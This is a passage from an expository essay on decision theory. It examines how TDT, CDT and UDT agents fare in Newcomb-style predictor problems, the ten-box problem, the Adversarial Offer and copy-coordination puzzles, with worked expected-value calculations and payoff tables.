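| 50% | $500,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 or $1,000 |
| 0.05% | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whenever TDT agents one-box, the CDT agent gets $1,000 more than they do. At a share of exactly 0.1%, TDT agents average $1,000 whether they one-box or two-box, but the CDT agent averages $2,000 if they break the tie by one-boxing and $1,000 if they break it by two-boxing. Below that share, everybody two-boxes and gets $1,000.

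A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a case in which the Predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The comment gives the CDT agent's average payoff as $500,500, but the correct figure is $501,000 because the agent always gets the $1,000 in box A. The case matters because the CDT agent still earns more on average, even though the Predictor treats the two theories symmetrically.

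A reply to that comment worked through all four combinations of choices. With the arithmetic corrected, the averages are:

| | CDT agents one-box | CDT agents two-box |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agents one-box | $1,000,000 each | TDT $500,000, CDT $501,000 |
| TDT agents two-box | TDT $501,000, CDT $500,000 | $1,000 each |

Each group does better if its own members one-box, whatever the other group does. CDT agents lose $499,000 by two-boxing, and TDT agents lose $500,000 as a result. The reply concluded that CDT agents simply make a mistake that costs TDT agents slightly more than it costs them. That is true of this version but not of the original problem, where the Predictor simulates only TDT agents. There, the outsider's two-boxing costs nobody anything, and no other choice would have earned the outsider more.

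If the Predictor simulates only CDT agents, box B is always empty and everybody gets $1,000. An outsider therefore gains from the problem only because the simulated agent follows a theory that recommends one-boxing.

### Proving that you are not the simulation

A TDT agent might try to get the money in both boxes by adopting the rule "two-box if you can prove that you are not the simulated agent, and otherwise one-box." drnickbone examined this rule in a follow-up post. It works if the Predictor shows the agent the simulated agent's code and the agent can compare that code with its own. To guarantee a match, the code has to include the agent's exact state on entering the room, with all its beliefs, preferences and limits on time and memory.

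A commenter on the original post illustrated the idea with two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a code comment giving each program's name. The Predictor simulates Alice and shows her code to everyone, including the simulated Alice. Alice sees that the code matches her own exactly, so she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Bob sees that it differs from his, reasons that Alice will one-box whatever he does, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

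If Bob treats a stray comment as proof that his choice is independent of Alice's, the two might defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and TDT agents would cooperate only with exact clones. The commenter answered that the prisoner's dilemma differs in structure from drnickbone's problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each see a program that matches their own except for the name, so they face the same problem and should reach the same answer. In drnickbone's problem, Alice faces a simulation of herself, while Bob faces a simulation of someone else.

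Another participant objected that Bob can't call the same code identical to his own in one game and different in the other. Bob can reply that the two programs are identical in both games but receive equivalent inputs only in the prisoner's dilemma. The reply seems sound, though it requires TDT to have a way to recognize equivalent inputs, and nobody had written one down.

Even if such a strategy exists, it can't protect every TDT agent. Alice still gets less than an outsider, and for each version of TDT there is a problem in which the Predictor simulates exactly that version.

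The strategy also fails if the Predictor hides the code. Suppose it says only that it picked one TDT program at random from all those in existence. No TDT agent can then prove that it isn't the simulated one, so they all one-box, while agents that don't use TDT take both boxes.

Under these conditions, a TDT agent that defines itself too narrowly can end up with much less money. Suppose there are 2,000 equally common versions of TDT, and each version counts only its own exact code as linked to its choice. By one-boxing, a version raises the probability that box B is full by 1/2,000, which is worth $500, but gives up $1,000. Every version therefore two-boxes, box B is always empty, and they all get $1,000. If they instead treat their choices as one output, because they all reason alike from the same information, they one-box and each get $1,000,000. The second approach fits TDT's logical node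 better, since the node represents an abstract computation rather than a particular piece of code.

Some commenters suggested that the agent could look to its surroundings, instead of its code, for evidence of whether it is being simulated. One proposed comparing the stars with historical records, or measuring how often cosmic rays flip bits in the agent's memory. drnickbone replied that the Predictor can by assumption simulate almost anything, and that the agent is usually in a sealed room. It might even have spent its whole life in the simulation.

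Evidence short of proof can still be good enough, as it was for the agent that spots more than 99.9% of simulations. Let g be the probability that a real agent finds some piece of evidence that it is real, and f the probability that a simulated agent finds the same evidence by mistake. An agent that two-boxes on finding the evidence averages

$1,000,000(1 − f) + $1,000g.

This is more than $1,000,000 if g is more than 1,000 times f. For example, if a real agent finds the evidence half the time, a simulated one must find it less than once in 2,000 times. For a strict proof, f is zero, so an agent that has one can use it even if such proofs are rarely found.

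### Two-boxing to hold rivals back

drnickbone also considered a TDT agent that two-boxes on purpose so that no other agent can outperform it. Such an agent might reason that TDT will spread faster if its followers match or beat their rivals at every opportunity, and that this will serve its goals in the long run.

The policy lowers the TDT agent's payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,000 and the outsider's from $1,001,000 to $1,000. The TDT agent gives up $999,000 to eliminate the outsider's $1,000 advantage. If it values each dollar an outsider loses at λ dollars of its own, the policy is worthwhile against one outsider only if λ exceeds 0.999. With ten outsiders for every TDT agent, a λ of 0.1 is enough.

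Spreading TDT in this way would make sense only if the two groups were competing with no one else. Any third party with a million dollars would move far ahead of both. The policy also does little to recruit new followers. A person deciding which program to enter would get $1,000 with either one, so the policy removes the reason to enter a CDT program but gives no reason to enter a TDT one. Yudkowsky's idea of defecting against submitted CDT programs has the same limit.

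A commenter on the follow-up post thought it was enough to answer drnickbone that the policy is available. A TDT agent that cares enough about holding rivals back can use it, and one that doesn't is right to take the million even though someone else gets more. This answers the charge that TDT agents choose badly by their own standards, but it doesn't restore the claim that nobody can do better.

### Whether the problem is fair

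Yudkowsky used the term *decision-determined* for the problems TDT was built for. In these problems, the payoff depends on a decision the agent really faces, and nothing else about the agent, such as its algorithm, genes or name, directly affects it. Chance events and facts outside the agent may also affect the payoff, so a problem with a Predictor that is right only 90% of the time can still qualify. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem does not qualify, because his Predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

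Yudkowsky gives an example of a plainly unfair problem, in which a Predictor hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves box B empty for all of them. drnickbone gives a similar case called Discrimination, in which the Predictor leaves box B empty for anyone running TDT. In both cases, no choice by these agents would put the million in the box.

drnickbone argues that the problem with the simulated TDT agent is different and at least as fair as Newcomb's. The Predictor never checks who is choosing. Anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000, whatever theory they follow.

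His critics reply that the two kinds of agent don't have the same options. By TDT's own reckoning, they are:

| | Chooser runs TDT | Chooser is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The columns differ only in the bottom row. No record of past games would reveal the difference, because TDT agents never two-box.

In an example of Yudkowsky's, everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. But everyone who took B had a particular gene, and B would have made people without that gene ill for only a day. So even if everyone who made the same choice in the past got the same payoff, the problem may not treat everyone alike. Yudkowsky responded by requiring that the mechanism use no information about the agent except its decision. This excludes the vaccines, whose effects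 depend on the patient's genes, but it doesn't clearly exclude drnickbone's problem, whose mechanism uses no information about the chooser at all.

One could tighten the rule to forbid a Predictor from choosing which agent to simulate based on its decision theory. That would exclude the original problem, but not a version in which the Predictor picks an agent at random from everyone who exists. If more than one agent in a thousand runs TDT, agents that don't run it still do better, and the problem can be described without naming any theory.

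A commenter tried to show that the problem is unfair by imagining TDT-prime, an agent identical to TDT except that the Predictor doesn't recognize it as a duplicate. TDT-prime would two-box and win, so the commenter concluded that the Predictor was penalizing TDT agents for being TDT agents. Others replied that the Predictor doesn't need to recognize anyone, because it simulates the same program no matter who is choosing. TDT-prime can safely two-box only if its choice is independent of the simulated one. A program that merely converted the dollar amounts to yen would go through the same reasoning and reach the same answer, so it could not safely two-box. With that correction, the example does support the critics, because an agent can reason as well as TDT does and get $1,000 more merely because the Predictor simulated a different program.

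Another commenter attributed the unfairness to a difference in information. Every outsider knows that it isn't the simulated agent, while a TDT agent doesn't know whether it is, because of the theory it runs and not because of anything it decides. The commenter therefore thought the two face different problems.

The critics have shown that a TDT agent gives up nothing it could have had by one-boxing, since two-boxing would have left it with $1,000. drnickbone has shown that Yudkowsky's criterion doesn't guarantee the result he wanted. Yudkowsky claimed that no agent could systematically outperform Gloria, his ideal chooser, on a decision-determined problem, and that a TDT agent with full knowledge of the problem would choose as she does. Gloria needs a fixed list of what each choice pays, the same for every agent. In drnickbone's problem, an agent that doesn't use TDT has such a list and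 should take both boxes, but a TDT agent doesn't have one, because the payoff for two-boxing depends on what TDT agents do.

A commenter compared the problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Adding one of those statements as an axiom still leaves others unproved. Similarly, one could patch TDT to handle the problem built around it, but the Predictor could then simulate the patched version. If the comparison holds, no theory does at least as well as every rival on all the problems that meet Yudkowsky's criterion. One participant proposed distinguishing two senses of "winning", getting as much as one can and getting more than anyone else. If a Predictor gave every CDT agent a billion dollars for turning up to Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent should still leave with $1,000,000 and not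 $1,000.

### The two-boxer's complaint

drnickbone noticed that defenders of TDT were now making an uncomfortably familiar excuse. To say that the Predictor rewards followers of an inferior theory is exactly what causal theorists say about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky quotes a version from the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel admits that she would like to have been Irene's type, but says that she is only wishing for Irene's options. The million was never available to her, so she was right to take the $1,000.

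Yudkowsky answers that Rachel envies only Irene's decision, since anyone who one-boxes gets the million, whatever their reason. That answer doesn't work against a TDT agent in drnickbone's problem. If TDT's output changed to two-boxing and nothing else changed, the agent would get $1,000, so it must envy more than the outsider's decision. A causal theorist won't accept this defense of TDT, because it relies on TDT's view of what would have happened. The causal theorist says that box B was already full, so the TDT agent could have taken another $1,000, just as Rachel did.

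Yudkowsky's test of what an agent would choose in advance avoids this disagreement. Rachel would turn herself into a one-boxer before the forecast and gain $999,000. drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent that expected his problem wouldn't also want to turn itself into a CDT agent. That would be awkward for TDT, whose agents aren't supposed to need such changes.

One commenter answered that the simulated agent would make the same change, so the real one would get only $1,000. This is true only if the simulated agent gets the same chance to change. Let z be the probability that it does. Changing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000z on average, and staying with TDT is worth $1,000,000, so the agent should change if z is below 0.001. If the Predictor always simulates an unmodified TDT agent, z is zero and the agent gains $1,000 by abandoning TDT. In that case, TDT fails Yudkowsky's test, though by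 much less than CDT does on Newcomb's problem.

The result is different if the Predictor draws the simulated agent from the actual population. A single TDT agent that changed to CDT without affecting the others would still gain $1,000. But if all of them changed, nobody would be left to one-box, and each would get only $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, each CDT agent would gain $999,000 by changing to TDT, however many others did the same. drnickbone's case against TDT is therefore strongest in the version most open to the charge of unfairness, where the Predictor always simulates TDT.

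One commenter thought the argument about fairness mattered less than which problems agents will actually meet. With the standard prizes, a CDT agent gets $999,000 less than a TDT agent in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 more in drnickbone's, so CDT would earn more overall only if drnickbone's problem were more than 999 times as common. The other problem in drnickbone's post has ten boxes and gives the CDT agent an average lead of about $900,000, which brings that ratio close to one.

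## The ten-box problem and the predictor's tie-breaking rule

Unlike the $1,000 lead in drnickbone's first problem, the outsider's lead of about $900,000 in the second depends on how the Predictor breaks ties. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the agent faces ten boxes numbered 1 to 10. One holds $1,000,000 and the others are empty. The agent must take exactly one box and forfeits any winnings if it tries to take more. The Predictor announces that it has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this same problem and has put the million in the box that agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied for least likely, it chose the lowest-numbered one.

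A TDT agent has a reason to choose at random here, which it didn't have in Newcomb's problem. Let x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀ be the probabilities with which it takes each box. They add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1/10. The money goes in a box with the smallest probability, and the real agent runs the same procedure as the simulated one, so it takes that box with the same small probability. Its chance of winning is therefore

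min(x₁, …, x₁₀) ≤ 1/10,

and it reaches 1/10 only by taking every box equally often. An agent that always takes the same box never wins. An agent that picks evenly among nine boxes never wins either, because the money is in the tenth. The best policy is to pick uniformly from all ten, which is worth $100,000 on average.

All ten boxes then tie, and the Predictor's rule selects box 1. An outsider can do the same calculation, take box 1 and win every time. With n boxes, the TDT agent wins one time in n and the outsider always wins, so drnickbone could bring the gap between their chances of winning as close to 100 percentage points as he liked by adding boxes.

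The TDT agent can also work out that the money is in box 1, but it can't use this knowledge. If it took box 1 for that reason, so would the simulated agent. Box 1 would then be the most likely choice, and the money would be in box 2. If both agents switched to box 2, the money would be in box 1 again. One commenter called the problem a reversed prisoner's dilemma because an agent is rewarded only for choosing differently from its opponent, and so does badly against itself.

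Another commenter noticed that the tie-breaking rule makes the usual game-theoretic solution, picking uniformly at random, unstable. If an opponent hides the money at random, an agent that picks uniformly cannot gain by doing something else. In the ten-box problem, picking uniformly guarantees that the money is in box 1, so an agent that treated the money's location as fixed would want to switch to that box. Picking uniformly is still the best policy when the agent's policy determines where the money goes, because any departure lowers the probability of picking the least likely box, which is where the predictor puts the money. In the Stackelberg terms used for blackmail, picking uniformly is the leader's best commitment however ties are broken.

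The ten-box problem also gives a TDT agent a stronger reason to turn itself into a CDT agent beforehand. Let z again be the probability that the simulated agent gets the same chance to change. Changing wins the million whenever the simulated agent still runs TDT, so it is worth at least $1,000,000(1 − z), while staying with TDT is worth $100,000. The agent should change whenever z is below 0.9, compared with 0.001 in drnickbone's first problem.

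### Other tie-breaking rules

A reader of drnickbone's post couldn't see why box 1 should have a special role. If the Predictor broke ties using something no agent could know, such as an internal clock reading, every agent would have to guess, and all would do equally well. drnickbone answered that the lowest-number rule was somewhat arbitrary, but that the problem needs some deterministic rule. With such a rule, anyone whose own choice isn't part of the calculation can work out where the money is, but for a TDT agent the result depends on what it chooses.

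The two positions are compatible, and extending drnickbone's problem shows how the tie-breaking rule affects each agent's chance of winning. Suppose the Predictor settles a ten-way tie by a lottery that picks box i with probability wᵢ. The lowest-number rule is the special case in which w₁ is 1. A TDT agent that picks uniformly wins with probability 0.1w₁ + 0.1w₂ + … + 0.1w₁₀, which is 0.1 for every lottery. An outsider who knows the weights takes the box with the largest weight and wins with that probability.

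| How the Predictor breaks a ten-way tie | Outsider wins | TDT agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest number, announced | 100% | 10% |
| Highest number, announced | 100% | 10% |
| Fair coin toss between boxes 1 and 10, announced | 50% | 10% |
| Random odd-numbered box, announced | 20% | 10% |
| Any of the ten boxes at random | 10% | 10% |

If the Predictor uses a fixed rule but keeps it secret, an outsider with no idea what the rule is has the same chance of winning as in the last row. If the outsider is 50% confident that the lowest number wins and otherwise knows nothing, its chance of winning is 55%. An outsider who knows nothing about the rule should be willing to pay up to $900,000 to learn it. Learning the rule wouldn't help a TDT agent, as long as the simulated agent had learned it too.

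An unfavorable tie-breaking convention could cost a refuser $100,000 in the blackmail problem, but the convention doesn't affect the TDT agent in the ten-box problem. The agent gets $100,000 on average under any tie-breaking rule because the Predictor puts the money in the box the agent is least likely to choose. The reader's clock would eliminate the outsider's lead without making the TDT agent richer.

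### Misplaced money and noisy estimates

The Predictor can make mistakes at two points, with very different effects on the outsider. drnickbone's post doesn't calculate either effect, but both calculations are short.

Suppose first that the Predictor calculates the right box but follows its rule only with probability r, and otherwise puts the money in one of the ten boxes at random. The outsider takes box 1 and wins with probability

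r + (1 − r)/10.

The outsider's chance of winning is 99.1% at r = 99% and 55% at r = 50%. Each percentage-point drop in r lowers the outsider's expected winnings by $9,000. The TDT agent's chance is r × min(x₁, …, x₁₀) + (1 − r)/10, so it should still pick uniformly, and it still wins 10% of the time.

Now suppose that the Predictor always follows its rule, but its estimate of each of the ten probabilities contains a small random error, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The chance that two estimates are exactly equal is zero, so the Predictor never has a tie to break. If the TDT agent picks uniformly, each box is equally likely to get the lowest estimate, and the outsider wins 10% of the time whichever box it takes.

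Errors reduce the outsider's chance from 100% to 10% regardless of their size, whether they are about one part in a trillion or one part in a hundred. The TDT agent can't exploit them either, because the more often it takes a box, the less likely that box is to hold the money. Chebyshev's sum inequality then implies that the agent can't beat the 10% chance it would have if the money were equally likely to be in any box.

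As the Predictor misplaces the money more often, the outsider's chance of finding it falls gradually, because box 1 remains the most likely place for it. If the Predictor's estimate is noisy instead, nothing distinguishes box 1 from the others. Yudkowsky's exception for problems of "split hairs" therefore applies to the outsider's result, but not to the TDT agent's.

Imprecision on the agent's side can hurt the outsider just as much. Suppose the Predictor is exact, but the TDT agent's random-number generator is slightly faulty, so the agent takes box 7 only 9.99% of the time and every other box a little more than 10%. The Predictor then puts the money in box 7, and the fault costs the TDT agent an average of $100. An outsider who knows about the fault takes box 7 and always wins, but one who assumes the generator is perfect takes box 1 and never does. The outsider must therefore know the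 TDT agent's probabilities as accurately as the Predictor does to be certain of the million.

### What counts as equal

Some commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* saw that measurement could remove the tie. One suggested that if the Predictor had to run the simulation repeatedly and count the results, it could never detect an exact balance, so the problem would disappear. drnickbone replied that the Predictor might prove from the simulated agent's code that the probabilities are equal, by checking where the program calls for random bits. Alternatively, it might treat the boxes as tied if their frequencies showed no significant difference after, say, a billion runs.

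A proof that the probabilities are equal may be hard to find, since the number of random bits a program uses can depend on the bits it has already received, and may have no limit. Even a simple program that picks one of ten boxes can need an unlimited number of bits. A fixed number of fair coin tosses can only give probabilities that are whole-number multiples of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and one tenth is not one of these. A program can toss four coins, which have 16 possible results, assign one result to each box, and start again if it gets one of the other six. It needs 6.4 tosses on average but has no maximum. The Predictor can easily prove equality here because each box has exactly one of the equally likely results, but a more complicated program may have no such symmetry.

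drnickbone thought that his second answer might raise the TDT agent's chance slightly above 10%, though he hadn't analyzed it in detail. The calculation confirms his guess. Suppose the Predictor treats a box as tied if its probability is within τ of the lowest. The TDT agent can then take box 1 slightly more often than the others without losing the tie. Its best policy is to take each of the other nine boxes with probability (1 − τ)/10 and box 1 with probability

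(1 − τ)/10 + τ = 0.1 + 0.9τ.

If τ is 0.0001, the TDT agent wins 10.009% of the time, which raises its average winnings by $90. The outsider still takes box 1 and wins.

This tolerance would be adequate for a billion runs. If the true probabilities are equal, the measured frequencies of two boxes typically differ by about 0.000014, so all ten boxes would almost always count as tied. A TDT agent that wanted the extra $90 would have to stop slightly short of the limit to allow for sampling error. If the Predictor instead put the money in the box with the lowest count, the two lowest counts would be equal less than once in 10,000 attempts. Against a TDT agent that picks uniformly, the outsider would then gain only about $8 by taking box 1 rather than guessing.

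With the same billion simulations, the outsider's lead can therefore be about $900,000 or about $8, depending on whether the Predictor ignores small differences. drnickbone is right that an imperfect Predictor can produce his result, but the Predictor needs a rule for which differences to ignore as well as a rule for which tied box to fill.

### A single simulated choice

Suppose the Predictor runs only one simulation, sees which box the simulated agent takes, and treats the other nine as tied for least likely to be taken. If the simulated agent takes box 1, the money goes in box 2. If it takes any other box, the money goes in box 1, so boxes 3 to 10 are always empty.

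The TDT agent now has no reason to use all ten boxes. Suppose it takes box 1 with probability x and box 2 with probability 1 − x, and that the real agent draws independently of the simulated one. It wins if one of them takes box 1 and the other takes box 2, which has probability

2x(1 − x).

The agent's chance of winning is greatest at x = 1/2, where it wins half the time. Giving any probability to boxes 3 to 10 would reduce that chance. The outsider knows that the money is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, so it also wins half the time. Each wins $500,000 on average, so the outsider has no advantage.

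A TDT agent that picked uniformly at random from all ten boxes would win 10% of the time. The money would be in box 1 whenever the simulated agent took another box, so the outsider would win 90% of the time by taking box 1. If the TDT agent instead chose between boxes 1 and 2 with equal probability, its average winnings would rise by $400,000 and the outsider's would fall by the same amount.

The improvement depends on the announced tie-breaking rule. If the Predictor instead chose at random among the nine boxes the simulated agent didn't take, the TDT agent's best strategy would be to pick uniformly at random, and both agents would win 10% of the time. Both agents benefit from knowing the rule when the Predictor runs a single simulation, but only the outsider benefits when the Predictor knows the exact probabilities.

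With two simulations, the Predictor puts the money in the lowest-numbered box that neither simulated agent took, which must be box 1, 2 or 3. The TDT agent does best by taking these boxes about 38%, 36% and 26% of the time, and it wins about 34% of the time. The outsider takes box 1 and wins about 38% of the time. Both win rates approach 10% as the number of simulations increases, as long as the Predictor uses the raw counts.

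All these results require the simulated and real agents to draw their random numbers independently. If both used the same list, they would always take the same box, and a TDT agent facing a Predictor that ran one simulation would never win.

### Whether every theory has a ten-box problem

A commenter pointed out that the problem isn't specific to TDT. The Predictor could simulate an agent that follows any decision theory X, and agents that follow X would then win at most 10% of the time. An agent that follows a different theory and has enough computing power could simulate X itself, find out where the money is and win. The commenter suggested that no theory can therefore be best on every problem.

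Whether this follows depends on how X tells its agents to choose and how the Predictor breaks ties. The possibilities are:

| What agents following X do | X agent wins | Outsider wins if the lowest number wins ties | Outsider wins if ties are broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take box 4 | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Take box 4 5% of the time and the others equally often | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Take every box equally often | 10% | 100% | 10% |

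If the Predictor breaks ties at random, an agent that picks uniformly does as well as any outsider. The commenter's argument then applies only to theories that recommend some other policy. It can show that every theory has a ten-box problem on which a rival does better only if outsiders can at least partly foresee how the Predictor breaks ties.

The same result can occur without a tie, but only if agents can't randomize. In another commenter's problem, the Predictor simulates the agent and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent didn't take. There is always exactly one such box, so the Predictor has no tie to break. An agent whose choice is fully predictable gets nothing, whatever theory it follows. The commenter added that the difficulty would disappear if the Predictor had simulated a different agent whose choice you could also predict. As an outsider, you could then take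 the $100 every time. Another participant replied that the simulated agent should choose each box with equal probability, as people do when picking a safe combination or escape route that someone else is trying to guess. If the simulated and real agents toss separate coins, both the agent and the outsider win half the time.

The argument also assumes that X recommends a definite action. A commenter doubted that CDT does so when the Predictor simulates a CDT agent, because the agent might never finish working out what the simulated agent will do. A CDT agent that thinks box 4 is most likely to contain the money will plan to take box 4. If it then notices its own plan, it will conclude that the simulated agent probably made the same plan and that the money is in another box.

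A simpler CDT agent might start by believing that each of the ten boxes is equally likely to hold the money, and never reconsider. If it breaks the tie by taking the lowest-numbered box, it always takes box 1. The Predictor therefore puts the money in box 2, and the agent never wins. If agents are equally likely to face the version built around TDT and the version built around this CDT agent, a TDT agent wins 10% of the time in the first and always wins in the second, averaging 55%. The CDT agent always wins in the first and never wins in the second, averaging 50%. Each theory does worse than its rival on its own version, but the TDT agent does better overall because it randomizes.

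This supports a reply from the same discussion that, although every theory fails on its own version, some may still do better than others on the remaining problems. Another reply was that we shouldn't use such problems to rank theories unless agents are particularly likely to meet one version.

At most, the ten-box argument shows that no theory does at least as well as every rival on every problem. It doesn't show that the followers of X have chosen badly, since no policy they could all follow would win more than 10% of the time.

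### The Adversarial Offer

A TDT agent can't lose money in the ten-box game if playing is free, and it would decline to play if the Predictor charged $100,001. In the terms used earlier, it is exploited only in the sense that it does worse than an outsider. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a CDT agent is exploited in the other sense, because it gives money to a seller when it could have declined.

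In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Both parties believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

A box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average and the seller makes an average profit of $0.25. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A TDT agent also declines if the seller's forecast follows the output of the agent's decision procedure, because buying either box is worth −$0.25 and declining is worth $0.

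A CDT agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ its probability that she predicted it would buy neither. The first box holds $3 with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to

2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has a 50% chance or better of holding $3. The CDT agent values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least $0.50, so it buys and loses $0.25 on average. As soon as it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

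The CDT agent prefers buying to not buying by at least $0.50, so the choice is never a tie. The loss also changes smoothly with the seller's accuracy. With $3 in the boxes, the seller profits whenever she is right more than two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that by reducing the prize, she can profit with any accuracy above 50%. At 51%, for example, a prize between $2.00 and about $2.04 attracts the CDT agent and still gives the seller a profit. They think this level of accuracy is realistic for human buyers, citing an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

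A CDT agent can still face a tie over which box to buy if it thinks both are equally likely to hold the money. If it always breaks the tie by taking the first box, the seller can predict its choice, and it loses money. If it could toss a coin that the seller couldn't predict, and she had filled one box, it would find the money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never gives the agent a positive reason to toss the coin, so whether it gains or loses depends on a tie-breaking habit to which it assigns no value.

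Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out this escape by letting the seller watch the buyer decide. If she sees the buyer toss a coin, she empties both boxes. The CDT agent now calculates that tossing a coin is worth about −$1, so it picks a box without tossing one and loses $0.25 on average, as before.

A TDT agent can also lose money because of its habits when the seller's accuracy has a different source. Suppose, as in the earlier gene test, that half the population carries a gene and nobody knows who has it. The gene affects only how people break ties: 75% of carriers take the first box when indifferent, and 75% of non-carriers take the second. The seller tests for the gene and fills the box that the buyer is less likely to take. No output of a TDT agent's procedure could change its genes, so the agent gives each box a 50% chance of holding $3, values each at a $0.50 profit, and buys one. If its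 tie-breaking follows the same 75% pattern, it loses $0.25 on average. An EDT agent that knows the statistics declines. The TDT agent would gain $0.50 on average if it tossed an unpredictable coin, but it calculates no advantage in doing so.

In a second version of the Adversarial Offer, a CDT agent accepts a sure loss to avoid a larger expected one. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent expects that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

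Causal theorists could try modifying CDT to accept only *ratifiable* choices, those that still look best to a CDT agent certain it will make them. In the Adversarial Offer, no definite choice is ratifiable. An agent certain that it will buy one box would prefer the other, and an agent certain that it will buy neither would think both are probably full, so it would prefer to buy one. Another proposal is for the agent to follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This agent avoids the $0.20 fee but still buys a box when it faces the offer alone.

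In a third modification, the buyer has several sets of probabilities instead of one, including one under which the first box is probably empty and another under which the second is. The buyer judges each act by the set that is worst for it, so neither box looks worth $1 and the buyer declines. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under every set of probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, and they give this modification as an example of the substantial change the theory would need.

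They also explain why they give more weight to a voluntary loss than to a smaller prize. A causal theorist can dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody is likely to face it. The Adversarial Offer is harder to dismiss this way because a seller who can predict CDT agents has an incentive to make it. There is no such incentive to run the ten-box problem for TDT agents, because whoever runs it pays each of them $100,000 on average and can't recover the money through an entry fee without driving them away.

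## How an agent can break, avoid or create a tie

In the ten-box problem, how the Predictor breaks a tie determines where the money is. Agents also face ties, because "choose the best option" doesn't specify a single act when two options are tied for best. An agent acting alone can use any tie-breaking rule, as Yudkowsky said of Gloria. The rule matters more when several copies of an agent face the same tie and have to coordinate their choices.

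Dai published an example in 2010. Omega copies an agent and assigns one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. If the copies choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose alike, they get nothing. There are four policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
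| A-first | A | B | $10 |
| B-first | B | A | $10 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |

Dai's original theory, which he now called UDT1, has each copy look for the best output for the number it has received. Copy 1 therefore has to work out what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. Dai showed that neither possible answer helps:

1. If A from copy 1 implies A from copy 2, then by symmetry B implies B. Both acts look worthless.
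2. If A from copy 1 implies B from copy 2, then by symmetry B implies A. Both acts look worth $10, so copy 1 has a tie. Suppose it breaks the tie alphabetically and picks A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way about its own number and also picks A, so they get nothing.

In UDT1.1, Dai's remedy, each copy ignores its number at first and compares the four policies. A-first and B-first tie at $10. If both copies break this tie alphabetically, they both adopt A-first. Each then looks up its own number, so copy 1 picks A, copy 2 picks B, and each gains $10. The same alphabetical rule always fails when the copies apply it to acts instead of policies. Dai suspected that TDT had the same flaw as UDT1 but wasn't sure.

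McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states UDT1.1 formally. For every policy f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives that history if it adopts f. The agent then finds f\*, the policy with the largest total, and responds to any input X with f\*(X). This definition picks out a single policy only if one total is larger than all the others. In Dai's problem two are equal, so the copies also need a tie-breaking rule, and it must be the same rule for both.

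Suppose instead that each copy breaks the tie at random, adopting A-first with probability x and B-first otherwise. They succeed if they adopt the same policy, which has probability

x² + (1 − x)².

If each copy tosses a fair coin, they succeed 50% of the time, the worst possible result. If each adopts A-first 90% of the time, they succeed 82% of the time. A coin does no harm if the agent tosses it before Omega makes the copies, because both copies then remember the same result. McAllister points out that an agent that remembers f\* doesn't need to repeat the calculation, and in this case remembering it also keeps the copies coordinated.

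Without the numbers, the copies can't guarantee that they will choose differently. They receive identical inputs, so they must use the same probability x of choosing A. They then choose differently with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most 50%. If they can exchange messages, they can make their own numbers by tossing coins. In one scheme from the forum, each copy tosses a coin n times, reads the results as a binary number and sends it to the other. The copy with the smaller number picks A and the other picks B. If the numbers are equal, each copy picks at random. With ten tosses each, the copies make the same choice about once in 2,000 attempts.

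Small calculation errors can undo UDT1.1's success. If each copy's estimate of a policy's value contains a tiny random error, neither copy finds an exact tie. Each adopts the policy it estimates to be better, so they agree only half the time. As with the Predictor's noisy estimates in the ten-box problem, this happens however small the errors are. The copies can avoid it by treating nearly equal policies as tied and breaking the tie alphabetically, if the margin for counting policies as tied is much larger than their errors.

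### Choosing a policy and breaking a tie

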